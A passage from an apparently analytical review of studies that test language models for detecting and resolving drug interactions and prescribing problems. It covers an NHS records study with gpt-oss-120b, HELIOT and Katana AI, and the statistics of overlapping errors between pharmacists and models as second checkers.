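Access to outside information can also make a model warn more often. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 83 lists of three to six drugs, each with at most one interaction according to Lexicomp. They asked about each list five times from memory and five times with one web search allowed. The search raised the average share of correct answers from 54.7% to 69.2%, with gains on interactions graded C and D. But on lists with no interaction, the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 40%.

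The two studies' results may have moved in opposite directions because their sources were of different types. The Korean database lists a pair only if it is contraindicated. A web search for several drugs and the word "interaction" will nearly always return something alarming, even if it concerns a different pair or a trivial effect.

The model must also be able to use what it reads. Barone and colleagues, at the University of Naples and Northwestern University, gave three small models a summary of up to 450 words for each drug and tested them on 100 examples. Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivity rose from 23% to 84%, while the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 80% to 73%. With the same kind of summaries, Mistral-7B's sensitivity rose only from 23% to 30%.

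Four free online checkers, including Drugs.com, missed 19% to 37% of the interactions in this test. Their databases may have had gaps, or the people who labelled the examples may have counted interactions that the checkers' editors considered unimportant.

### HELIOT and the patient's past reactions

*HELIOT* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, 2025) describes a system that gives the language model a narrower job. The system, built at the University of Salerno and Amsterdam University Medical Center, checks a new drug against the patient's past drug reactions.

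The system first retrieves the patient's clinical notes and the drug's ingredients, which are taken from Italian product leaflets. A dictionary of synonyms for 1,035 ingredients lets it recognise "acetylsalicylic acid" as aspirin. The model then reads the notes and classifies the type and severity of any relevant reaction. A fixed table, rather than the model, determines whether the result is an interrupting alert, a quieter one or none.

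The paper gives the example of a patient who had a mild rash with the antibiotic amoxicillin but has since tolerated the related drug cephalexin. Conventional software can't read that history in the notes, so it may keep warning about cephalexin.

The main test used 1,000 synthetic cases, which scripts generated from templates and clinicians reviewed. With GPT-4o, HELIOT identified the severity correctly in every case, including 133 life-threatening reactions. It gave 429 interrupting alerts, 55% fewer than the 959 from a "traditional" system. The paper's abstract gives a slightly smaller reduction of 50% to 53%. A shorter paper by De Vito and colleagues reports 455 interrupting alerts for what appears to be the same test.

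The 959 seems to come from an assumption about conventional software rather than a test of it, since it equals the total minus the 41 patients who had no recorded reaction or only an unrelated one. The 530 interruptions that HELIOT avoided were for 355 patients who had already tolerated the drug and 175 whose milder reactions needed only a quiet alert. The size of the reduction therefore depends on how many such patients the researchers put in the test.

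Real patients may offer less room for improvement. The researchers also ran HELIOT on 162 patients from an Italian records company, 48 of whom had notes about past reactions. Only two of the 48 had documented tolerance of the prescribed drug, compared with more than a third of the synthetic cases. All 162 prescriptions were considered safe, so the test could show whether HELIOT raised needless alerts but not whether it missed reactions.

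The same approach might work for interactions. If the notes show that a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years with stable blood tests, a quiet reminder may be enough. De Vito and colleagues did not test this.

### Katana AI in an Irish hospital

In *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues (2026) compared Katana AI, a specialised language model, with pharmacists and ChatGPT. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they reviewed the charts of 39 surgical inpatients, who had 293 prescribed drugs in total. They used the British National Formulary (BNF), the main UK handbook on medicines, as the reference standard.

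Katana AI reported 125 interactions, and 117 were correct. This is a positive predictive value of 93.6%, which the paper calls "accuracy". The pharmacists' value was 85.9%, and ChatGPT's was much lower. Katana AI took an average of 32 seconds per review, ChatGPT 31 seconds and the pharmacists 227 seconds. The comparison leaves out the time a pharmacist would need to check Katana AI's warnings.

These figures don't show how many interactions each reviewer missed. A tool that reported only one interaction, and was right about it, would score 100%. The team's pilot study of 19 patients is more revealing. In Ajeet Singh, Sivakumar and Hennessey, in *Pilot testing of an AI-powered prescribing support tool for identifying drug-drug interactions*, the counts were:

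| Reviewer | Interactions reported | Confirmed in the BNF | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katana AI | 49 | 47 | 96% |
| Pharmacists | 81 | 73 | 90% |
| ChatGPT | 142 | 92 | 65% |

The paper gives Katana AI's share as 97.9%, but 47 of 49 is 95.9%. More importantly, ChatGPT's results imply that the BNF listed at least 92 interactions among these patients, if the researchers counted each one once. In that case, Katana AI found at most 51% of them and the pharmacists at most 79%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's mention of only two missed interactions.

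ChatGPT found almost twice as many confirmed interactions as Katana AI, but it gave 50 unconfirmed warnings, between two and three per patient, while Katana AI gave two in total. Katana AI may have a much higher threshold for warning, and the main study could have the same problem. Many of the interactions Katana AI left out may also have been minor, but the pilot's published counts don't separate them by severity.

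The researchers work in the urology department of Mercy University Hospital in Cork. They declared that they had no funding or conflicts of interest for the pilot, but the abstract of the main study includes no declaration. The tool's maker is probably Katana Healthcare, which the state agency Enterprise Ireland lists as a winner of a competition for health AI projects. Sivakumar and colleagues describe healthcare models of this kind as trained on validated drug references. If Katana AI was trained on the BNF, that would explain part of its agreement with the BNF.

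### Clinical products now in use

*Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared ClinicalKey AI, a commercial product that answers from the publisher Elsevier's library, with Lexidrug on 280 drug pairs known to interact. The two agreed on the mechanism for more than 99% of pairs, although the only options were pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic.

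ClinicalKey AI and Lexidrug agreed much less about what to do. ClinicalKey AI advised avoiding 174 of the combinations and modifying treatment for 32, while Lexidrug advised avoiding 110 and modifying treatment for 108. ClinicalKey AI also rated the evidence as strong for 85% of pairs, compared with 23.5% for Lexidrug. The study suggests that ClinicalKey AI may rate evidence as strong because it comes from a reputable source, although even good journals publish reports of single cases.

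The disagreement was sharpest for certain cancer drugs, such as erlotinib, taken with drugs that suppress stomach acid. Less acid can cut the absorption of these cancer drugs by 40% to 60%. ClinicalKey AI often advised avoiding the combination, which could leave the patient with untreated stomach symptoms or a less effective cancer drug. It named an alternative drug for 278 pairs, compared with 150 for Lexidrug, but nobody checked whether the alternatives were suitable, and the study included no harmless pairs.

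OpenEvidence, which wrote the cases for the anaesthesia study of GPT-5, answers doctors' questions with references to the medical literature. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not check whether the sources supported the answers. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison checked this for questions about drug treatment and found errors in both the answers and the summaries of sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026). The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* covered 11 studies and found that the tool did best on questions with a clear guideline, while its accuracy varied in complex cases.

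It is unclear whether such products beat general models. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a vendor's article, describes two 2026 comparisons with opposite results. In an NYU Langone study in *Nature Medicine*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI product. In a later study of 620 questions that users had submitted to OpenEvidence, doctors rated OpenEvidence higher. JMIR (2026) reports an allegation by OpenEvidence that the researchers behind what appears to be the first study had an undisclosed interest in a competing tool. Neither comparison was specifically about drug interactions.

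### Errors that better facts can't fix

A database can correct a forgotten interaction, an invented one or a missing fact about a new drug, as long as it has the entry and the system finds it. It can't help when the model already has the decisive fact and doesn't use it. *RxEval* (2026) examined 137 cases in which two Gemini models chose a drug on the patient's allergy list, which was already in the prompt. Repeating the list at the end of the prompt corrected 117 of them (85%). Some of these errors might have disappeared if the researchers had asked again with the original prompt, so the effect of the repetition is probably smaller. Ordinary software that compared the chosen drug with the list could have caught all 137.

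Better facts about drugs also don't show how serious an interaction is for a particular patient, as the advice on cancer drugs and stomach acid illustrates. Training models on patient profiles hasn't solved this either, because those models did badly on real records. Nor can a drug database show that a patient buys ibuprofen at the supermarket if nobody has written it down.

Models miss many prescribing errors even with retrieval and a professional's help. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested detection of 91 errors of various kinds from 16 specialties. A pharmacist working with a retrieval-based model did better than either alone, but identified only 61% of the errors.

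## From spotting a conflict to resolving it in real patient records

A warning helps a patient only if someone then makes the right change to the treatment. In a study published in December 2025, Normand and colleagues tested a language model on both steps, using the records of real NHS patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem with their medicines, but it named every problem and proposed the right remedy for only 71 of those patients.

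### 277 patients from Cheshire and Merseyside

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025. For each patient, the model read a chronological list of coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. Without consulting outside sources, it then listed any problems and proposed a specific intervention, such as stopping a drug or ordering a test.

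The records did not show which patients had a problem. Patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of medication reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. One experienced clinician therefore judged every case, viewing the patient's record and the model's output side by side.

The researchers chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are fixed rules for spotting risky prescriptions, such as an NSAID for someone with a peptic ulcer. Another hundred met none but were similar to the first group in age, sex and number of prescriptions. For the last hundred, who also met none, they picked 50 patients the model had flagged and 50 it had not. They excluded 23 patients because of poor data, leaving 277.

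### Three levels of success

| Level | Correct | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a patient who had a problem | 206 | 206 | 100% |
| Identified all the problems | 121 | 206 | 58.7% |
| Then proposed the right intervention | 71 | 121 | 58.7% |
| Raised no flag for a patient without a problem | 59 | 71 | 83.1% |

The output was fully correct for 71 + 59 = 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. The same model would score higher in a group with fewer problems, because it was much better at leaving a sound regimen unchanged than at correcting a flawed one.

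In 85 patients, the model got only some of the problems right. For 57 of them, it listed at least one problem that the clinician rejected. For the other 28, every problem it listed was correct, but it missed at least one other. At the last level, the model proposed interventions that were completely wrong for four of 121 patients and partly right for another 46.

These results cover every kind of prescribing problem, including wrong doses and missing blood tests, and the paper does not score drug conflicts separately. The closest measure is its analysis of eight safety indicators, six of which describe conflicts, such as a beta-blocker in a patient with asthma or warfarin with an antibiotic. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that the problem the indicator flagged needed action. The model identified that problem in 43 of them and proposed the right intervention for 40 of the 43 (93%).

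A model may therefore resolve a familiar conflict much more reliably than it resolves the problems in a patient's whole treatment. But this analysis had no category for partly correct interventions, so its standard may have been more lenient than that of the main analysis. If partly correct answers had counted in the main analysis, the model would have scored 117 out of 121 (97%).

Applying fixed rules also takes judgement. The clinician saw no need to act on the indicator in 22 of the 73 patients who met one. All nine patients with an NSAID and a peptic ulcer needed a change, but only six of the ten with a beta-blocker and asthma did.

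### The 178 failures

Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting confidently on incomplete information | 51 | Stopping a woman's contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a very frail 80-year-old |
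| Misunderstanding how the NHS works in practice | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets that together made up the intended dose |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Treating Monomil XL, a heart drug, as if it contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Pursuing the right goal by an unsafe route | 23 | Stopping an antidepressant at once when the patient needed to taper it |

Only 25 of the failures (14%) were factual errors, and the researchers call the other 153 contextual. They conclude that giving models more medical knowledge would not fix most failures.

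Some failures could belong to either group. The first row includes nine cases where the model missed a danger, such as methotrexate prescribed without the folic acid that should accompany it. Some misunderstandings of NHS practice came from gaps in knowledge about which tablet strengths exist, and failing to taper a drug can also reflect a gap in knowledge. But even if all nine missed dangers, 30 misunderstandings and four tapering errors count as gaps in knowledge, 110 of the 178 failures remain contextual.

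The prompt included some of the missing context, namely that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose and that very frail patients may not need preventive drugs. The model still made both kinds of mistake. In Yeh and colleagues' invented patients, by contrast, models applied laboratory cut-offs almost perfectly when the prompt stated them. A numerical cut-off is easier to apply than an instruction to consider frailty, and the NHS records were much longer, averaging about 1,000 events per patient.

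One of the factual errors involved a version of the triple whammy. An 82-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease took furosemide and candesartan, an angiotensin receptor blocker, and rubbed an ibuprofen gel on sore muscles. The model detected the combination and recommended that she stop the gel immediately to protect her kidneys, but the clinician pointed out that far too little ibuprofen from a gel reaches the blood to cause that harm.

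### Withholding the rheumatologist's drug

Another patient took methotrexate, an immunosuppressant, for a rheumatological disease and naproxen for pain. NSAIDs such as naproxen can slow the kidneys' removal of methotrexate, which can then build up and damage the bone marrow. The model recognised this interaction and recommended withholding the methotrexate. The clinician objected that this could bring back a serious disease, and said the model should have advised consulting the rheumatologist first.

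The paper describes the case in two ways. In the main text, the interaction is the reason for withholding methotrexate. In the appendix, the model recommends withholding it until the patient has had counselling about drinking less alcohol. The clinician's objection applies either way, but the difference makes it harder to tell which problem the recommendation was meant to address.

A doctor can remove an interaction between two drugs by changing either one. The drugs' names are enough to detect the conflict, but choosing which drug to change requires knowing why the patient takes each one and what would happen without it. A doctor who prescribed both usually knows this, but if two specialists prescribed them, each may know only half of what the decision requires. Stopping the naproxen would have removed this interaction without disturbing the rheumatologist's treatment, but the model chose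 to stop the drug whose loss could do more harm.

The model made similar recommendations for two patients with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The first, a 76-year-old woman, had recently started verapamil to slow her heart, but verapamil can worsen heart failure. The model recommended stopping it immediately, although her heart could then have raced. The second patient had low blood pressure while taking four drugs that can reduce it. The model rightly recommended stopping one, but it named the beta-blocker, which also controlled the patient's heart rate. The clinician would have stopped amlodipine instead.

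The prompt probably encouraged such decisions. To keep the model from just telling everyone to see a doctor, the researchers instructed it to propose actions that "directly" resolve the danger. A referral to a specialist counted only if the model also said what needed to happen. The prompt's example of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", although the danger came from combining verapamil with a beta-blocker.

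Normand and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have contributed to the overconfidence. In 42 cases, the model acted before gathering information it needed, and in another 12 it proposed a treatment when it should have started with an assessment. These 54 cases make up 30% of all failures. But the prompt did not forbid consulting anyone. The model could have answered "stop naproxen, and ask the rheumatologist whether the methotrexate dose is still safe". Running the same cases with a prompt that explicitly allows such an answer would show how much the instructions contributed.

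### How harmful the mistakes would have been

A clinician also rated the likely harm if someone followed the model's faulty advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One case, the advice to stop verapamil, could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause death.

The paper describes these as ratings of individual failures, but the percentages match 71, 64, 11 and 1 out of 147, the number of patients without a fully correct output. If the ratings are per patient, following the model blindly would have caused moderate or severe harm to 12 of the 277 patients, about one in 23. Most patients in the study were chosen for their complexity or risky prescriptions, so the rate among ordinary patients could well be lower.

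### Complex patients, repeated runs and other models

To see which patients were hardest, the researchers scored each output from 0 to 1, averaging how well it identified the problems and how suitable its intervention was. The mean score was 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. These three factors tend to occur together, and none had a clear effect of its own. Combined, they explained only 10% of the variation in scores.

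Part of the decline may come from the scoring. The model earns full marks for raising no flag on a patient with nothing wrong, and such patients are probably more common among those on few drugs.

The model's answers also varied across ten runs on the same record. To measure this, another language model scored each output, also from 0 to 1, by comparing it with the clinician's judgements. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55, and only 14% of patients had highly consistent results. The automated scorer was much more stable, so most of the variation came from the model under test.

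The same scorer compared six configurations:

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning effort | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 0.426 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 0.334 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.239 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.196 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to high increased the share of real problems found from 57% to 62%, but lowered the share of listed problems that were real from 69% to 62%. Medical training helped MedGemma somewhat, but it still scored well below the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The researchers conclude that size and general reasoning ability matter more for this task than medical training.

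The comparison favours gpt-oss-120b, the model at the top of the table. The clinician had reviewed only its output, and it then turned the clinician's comments into the list of correct answers. If Gemma raised a valid concern that neither gpt-oss-120b nor the clinician had mentioned, the scorer would have counted it as wrong. This bias could also help explain why medium effort, the setting the clinician reviewed, beat high effort. The large gaps between models are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

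The researchers also added a line to each record giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The average score was about 0.47 for all three.

### A reviewer who had seen the answer

The clinician read the model's output before deciding whether a patient had a problem, which may have made the clinician more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. Repeated runs of the model offer a way to estimate this effect. If the original output did not influence the clinician's decisions, a fresh run should agree with them about as often as the original run did.

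When the model had flagged a patient, it did so again in 96.4% of later runs. When it had not, it stayed silent in only 62.9%. Normand and colleagues applied these rates to the 206 patients with a problem and the 71 without:

(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 = 87.8%

The clinician had agreed with the original flags in 95.7% of patients. The researchers treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect of anchoring.

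The effect may be slightly larger, because the 62.9% applies only to patients the model had not originally flagged, and it had flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem. If false alarms recur as often as correct flags, using the rate for flagged patients for those 12 lowers the expected agreement to about 85% and widens the gap to 10 or 11 points.

Anchoring casts the most doubt on the 100% sensitivity. The clinician found no problem in any of the 59 patients the model had not flagged, but by the model's own rates, another run would have flagged about 22 of them. If the clinician had seen those flags, they might have accepted some. This calculation covers only the decision to flag a patient. Anchoring may also have made the clinician more willing to accept the model's list of problems and its interventions.

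The model flagged about 46% of a wider group of patients who met no safety indicator. The clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 such flags in the study, which implies that about 42% of these adults needed a change to their treatment. That could be true, or the clinician may have set a low bar after reading a plausible explanation. Either way, a practice with 10,000 similar adults would have about 4,600 flags to review.

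A second clinician who judged the records without seeing any output would give a better estimate. The researchers had limited time and restricted access to the data, and chose to have one person review many patients in detail.

### What the records left out

The NHS study's data contained no free-text clinical notes, which often explain why a doctor chose a drug. *RxReduce*, which describes a system for finding hospital patients who could stop taking a drug for stomach acid, states that these reasons are often scattered through a patient's chart. A medication review can require scanning hundreds of pages. The model might have avoided some of its failures in the NHS study if it had had access to such notes.

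Drugs prescribed by other services can also be missing from the record. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her general practice record, so the model recommended starting it urgently. She must already have been using insulin, because people with her condition can't live without it, and the clinician concluded that a hospital service supplied it. A model using only that record would also be unable to detect a conflict with a drug supplied by the hospital.

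The model also made errors when the record contained the information it needed. An 84-year-old woman on warfarin had a prescription for an antibiotic, with a note telling her to stop her simvastatin during the course. The model treated the simvastatin as still in use and recommended stopping it.

The model was modest by the standards of late 2026. Current leading models would probably make fewer factual errors and may be better at recognising when to ask for more information, but no published study appears to have repeated the three-level test with one.

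### Newer studies in real care

Models can look much better on exam questions. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) reports that leading models outperformed pharmacists on a range of prescription-review tasks, especially complex multiple-choice questions. Newer studies of real patients are less conclusive about conflicts. Ceylan and colleagues' intensive-care study measured only detection, and the studies below included few patients taking many drugs.

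*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding et al., 2026) tested whether a model helps pharmacists. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 outpatient prescriptions. For each prescription, one worked alone and the other saw the output of Qwen3-14B, a small model with access to the drugs' package inserts. With the model, sensitivity was 98% instead of 55%, and the average review took about half as long.

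None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction or a confirmed contraindication. The typical prescription had only two drugs, and the model had no information about what else the patient was taking. Nearly all the errors in the prescriptions were wrong doses or drugs that did not suit the diagnosis. The study therefore gives no evidence that the model finds real conflicts, but it does show that the model can report interactions that don't exist, which happened in 16 prescriptions when it had no package inserts. It still made interaction errors in eight prescriptions when it had the inserts.

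The pharmacists caught most of the model's mistakes but not all. It wrongly flagged 15 prescriptions, and they accepted five of those flags.

Clinicians in Kenya accepted bad advice more often. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinic staff had asked GPT-4o for advice. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations, most often because it recommended an unsuitable medicine. Staff fully adopted the potentially harmful advice in 25 of these cases and partly adopted it in 42, so it influenced the final record in 58% of the 115. In 118 consultations, GPT-4o's advice reduced a risk in the staff's original notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

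A later version of the system did better on safety. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses to notes it had marked as seriously wrong, and rated 918 as safe or mostly safe and 42 as unsafe or somewhat unsafe. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, so the trial provides little evidence about people who take many drugs prescribed by several specialists.

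## Using a model to check for conflicts between human specialists

The woman with heart failure and a worn-out knee had three prescribers, and none of them had a reason to look at all her drugs together. A language model could review the full list, but no published study appears to have given a model orders from several human specialists and counted how many conflicts between those orders it found. The cases for and against such a check therefore rest on arguments and on evidence from similar tasks.

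### One reviewer for the whole regimen

Specialists know their own drugs far better than those of other specialties, and if they check only their own orders, they leave most of the drug pairs in a shared regimen unchecked. A language model is trained on texts from cardiology, orthopaedics and psychiatry, so it can compare a heart drug with a painkiller as easily as with another heart drug. It can check every pair of drugs, then every drug against every diagnosis, and repeat this for a thousand more patients without fatigue.

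Pharmacists already check for these conflicts, but they have little time for each check. China requires a review of every prescription before a pharmacy dispenses it. Huang and colleagues describe pharmacists who face hundreds to thousands of prescriptions a day and apply the standards unevenly. *Human-Level and Beyond* suggests that clinical pharmacists usually specialize in particular areas of treatment and are less confident outside them.

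A hospital can evidently get some of the benefit of a second reviewer from a conventional interaction checker, without a language model. In the *Medication in older patients reviewed multiple ways (MORE) study*, geriatricians, an outpatient pharmacist and conventional software reviewed older patients' medicines at a Dutch hospital. The software commented on an average of 1.8 of seven categories of problem, compared with 0.9 for the geriatricians, and it made more remarks about contraindications, interactions and side effects. These figures count all remarks, whether or not they were useful. A language model is worth adding only if it finds conflicts that the checker can't, such as one with a disease mentioned only in a letter, or filters out warnings that don't apply.

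### Gaps a model could inherit

Specialists write much of the medical literature for their own field, and models learn from it. For example, the guidelines that Dumbreck and colleagues examined mentioned very few of the potentially serious interactions with drugs for other diseases. Ordinary text also mentions contraindications much less often than what drugs treat. If no specialist has noticed a conflict, nobody has written about it, and the model would have to work it out from the drugs' mechanisms.

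This objection is weaker for listed interactions. Drug labels and interaction databases are organised by drug, so they cover the interaction between ramipril and naproxen whichever doctors prescribe them. A model is more likely to share specialists' gaps in knowledge where these sources contain little information, as they do on dangers that arise only when a patient takes three drugs together.

Models also make mistakes that a pharmacist would rarely make. In Normand and colleagues' NHS study, the model mistook a heart drug for one containing a blood thinner. A human reviewer would easily catch that error, so when a model and a reviewer work together, the harm comes mainly from conflicts that both miss.

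### Why overlapping errors matter

Suppose that human reviewers miss 30% of conflicts and a model misses 10%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the model's errors were unrelated to the humans', it would also miss 10% of the conflicts that the humans missed, and 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of all conflicts would escape both. But the conflicts that humans miss are probably harder than average. If the model misses 25% of those, 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% escape. For 1,000 conflicts, the results are:

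| | Model finds | Model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans find | 675 | 25 | 700 |
| Humans miss | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The overall miss rates of the model and the human specialists are of very little use for estimating how many conflicts both miss. If the model missed 100 of 1,000 conflicts, the share missed by both could range from zero, if the humans found all 100, to 10%, if they found none of them.

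A model that misses fewer conflicts overall can be a worse second checker. If a model missed 20% of all conflicts, and also 20% of those that humans missed, 6% of all conflicts would escape both checks. That is fewer than would escape with the model in the table, which misses half as many conflicts overall.

As models improve, they may share a larger proportion of their remaining errors with humans. For example, a model might miss only 4% of conflicts, always because one of the drugs was absent from the record. If human reviewers used the same record and missed 30% of conflicts overall, their misses would include all of that 4%. If the model's errors were unrelated to the reviewers', both would miss only 1.2% of conflicts.

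The calculation also assumes that someone acts on every correct warning, but doctors override most alerts from conventional checkers. If they dismissed a third of the 225 warnings about conflicts that humans had missed, another 75 conflicts would go uncorrected, doubling the uncorrected share from 7.5% to 15%.

### Pharmacists with and without a model

For *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Ong, Jin and colleagues wrote 23 fictional cases from 12 specialties, containing 61 prescribing errors. GPT-4, with access to drug monographs and hospital guidelines, identified 19 of the errors (31.1%). Three junior pharmacists who could see the model's answers identified 33 (54.1%), so at least 14 must have come from the pharmacists. But the study has no score for pharmacists working alone, so it doesn't show which errors the model caught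 that they would have missed.

In September 2025, the journal version, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, added a test in which six pharmacists each reviewed some cases alone and others with a model's output. The test used 91 errors in 40 cases from 16 specialties. The researchers had tried five models with and without retrieval, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet without retrieval because retrieval lowered its accuracy from 51% to 49%. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem, proposed a suitable action and created no significant new risk.

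Pharmacists correctly assessed 46% of the errors alone and 61% with Claude. The differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the improvement may be due to chance. The models in both versions are long out of date.

The paper doesn't report which errors the pharmacists and the model each missed, but the averages allow a rough estimate of the overlap. Alone, the pharmacists missed 54% of errors and the model missed 49%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 0.54 × 0.49 = 26% of errors, and a pharmacist who used every correct suggestion would have caught 74%. The actual figure was 61%. If overlap explained the whole difference, both would have missed 39% of errors, so the model would have missed 39/54 = 72% of the errors that pharmacists missed, compared with 49% overall.

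Other explanations are just as plausible. The pharmacists had 90 minutes for seven or eight complex cases and may have overlooked or rejected correct suggestions. Some suggestions may also have misled them. With the model, they did better on interactions and every other type of error except wrong doses, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. The table of 1,000 conflicts leaves out this kind of loss because it is based on the assumption that humans still find everything they would have found alone.

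The choice of errors limits both versions more seriously. Ong and colleagues adapted them from their hospital's records of reported errors and pharmacists' interventions. A conflict that every doctor and pharmacist missed would probably never have entered those records. The test therefore can't show whether a model finds such conflicts, which are the ones a hospital most needs a second checker to find.

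### Pharmacists and models in the same exam

*Human-Level and Beyond* introduced RxBench, a set of prescription-review questions from Chinese training textbooks for clinical pharmacists. Twenty-seven pharmacists from three hospitals took a two-hour, closed-book exam of 100 questions, and 18 models answered the same questions. Some questions had one correct option, some had several, and the rest asked for a written review of a prescription.

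| | One correct option (51 questions) | Several correct options (10 questions) | Written review (39 questions, score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.1% (Grok-4) | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B) | 0.43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Principal pharmacists | 90.2% | 23.3% | 0.32 |
| Pharmacists of the lowest rank | 83.3% | 22.4% | 0.25 |

The top row favors the models because it shows the best of 18 in each column. The middle column exaggerates the gap because an answer had to include exactly the right options, and the pharmacists' F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.77 show that they usually got most of them. Even the best model did poorly on the written reviews, which are closest to real work.

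The paper reports average scores for each rank of pharmacist but doesn't report which questions the pharmacists and the models each got wrong. On the 51 questions with one correct option, Grok-4 made three errors and the principal pharmacists made about five on average. Grok-4 and a principal pharmacist with five errors could have missed anywhere from zero to three of the same questions.

The researchers must have had the data to work this out, because they compared scores with McNemar's test, which uses the number of questions that only one of two test-takers got wrong. They published the test results without those numbers. The lack of a significant difference between leading models is also not a sign that the models make the same errors, though the researchers treat it as one. Two models that each failed ten completely different questions would show no difference on this test either.

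The suggestion that pharmacists struggle outside their own field is also untested. The questions range from heart disease to psychiatry, so the researchers could compare each pharmacist's scores inside and outside their specialty. If pharmacists' scores fell sharply outside their specialty and a model's didn't, that would be good evidence for using a model to check for conflicts across specialties.

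### What one reviewer found and the other missed

A Dutch study by Hoope and colleagues, *Conducting medication reviews*, comes closest to measuring the overlap. A geriatric internist and a hospital pharmacist had reviewed the medicines of 51 patients and suggested 183 interventions. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same patient data, along with guidelines for people taking many drugs. Two pharmacists then scored how well its suggestions agreed with the clinicians', and an expert team reviewed ChatGPT's additional suggestions.

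According to *ChatGPT agreed with pharmacists 27.7% of the time*, a marketing article by the company CarePathIQ, 84 of ChatGPT's 202 suggestions were incorrect and 19 were valid interventions that the clinicians had missed. That is about four incorrect suggestions for every valid new one. The article gives the error rate as 33.7%, but 84 of 202 is 41.6%.

The 27.7% agreement would correspond to 56 of ChatGPT's 202 suggestions matching the clinicians' interventions. If that is how it was calculated, ChatGPT missed about 127 of the clinicians' 183 interventions, and the clinicians missed 19 of ChatGPT's 75 valid suggestions.

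These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many valid interventions both the clinicians and ChatGPT missed, by a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. The clinicians found 56 of ChatGPT's 75 valid interventions, or about 75%. If the 183 they found in total were the same share of all valid interventions, there were 183 × 75/56 ≈ 245. Together, the clinicians and ChatGPT found 202, so both missed about 43. This assumes that what one missed was unrelated to what the other missed. If they tended to miss the same problems, the true number is higher. The interventions also included any change to a patient's medicines, so the estimate is not specific to drug conflicts.

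Many studies can't support even this estimate because they use the pharmacist's judgement as the reference standard. In *DrugGPT*, a pharmacist and three AI models assessed 50 hospital prescriptions for a group of anticoagulants. One model, also called DrugGPT, agreed with the pharmacist every time, so it would have added nothing as a second checker for that pharmacist. If it had found a real problem that the pharmacist missed, the study would have counted the finding as an error.

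*Real-world evaluation of large language models in detecting drug-related problems* (2026) compares models with clinical pharmacists in haematology. It is a concordance study, which measures how much reviewers agree. An agreement rate doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. Finding that out requires an independent expert to judge each disagreement without knowing which reviewer raised the problem.

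### AI specialists and a coordinator

Several teams have built systems in which copies of a language model, called agents, play different roles and combine their advice. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, tested three arrangements on four cases prepared by clinicians:

- One agent, playing a general practitioner, writes a treatment plan straight away.
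- The same agent first lists the goals of treatment and the conflicts in the current plan, then writes a new one.
- The agent lists the goals and conflicts, then passes each conflict that needs outside expertise to one or more specialist agents. If several specialists are involved, they debate for up to five rounds. The general practitioner then merges their advice.

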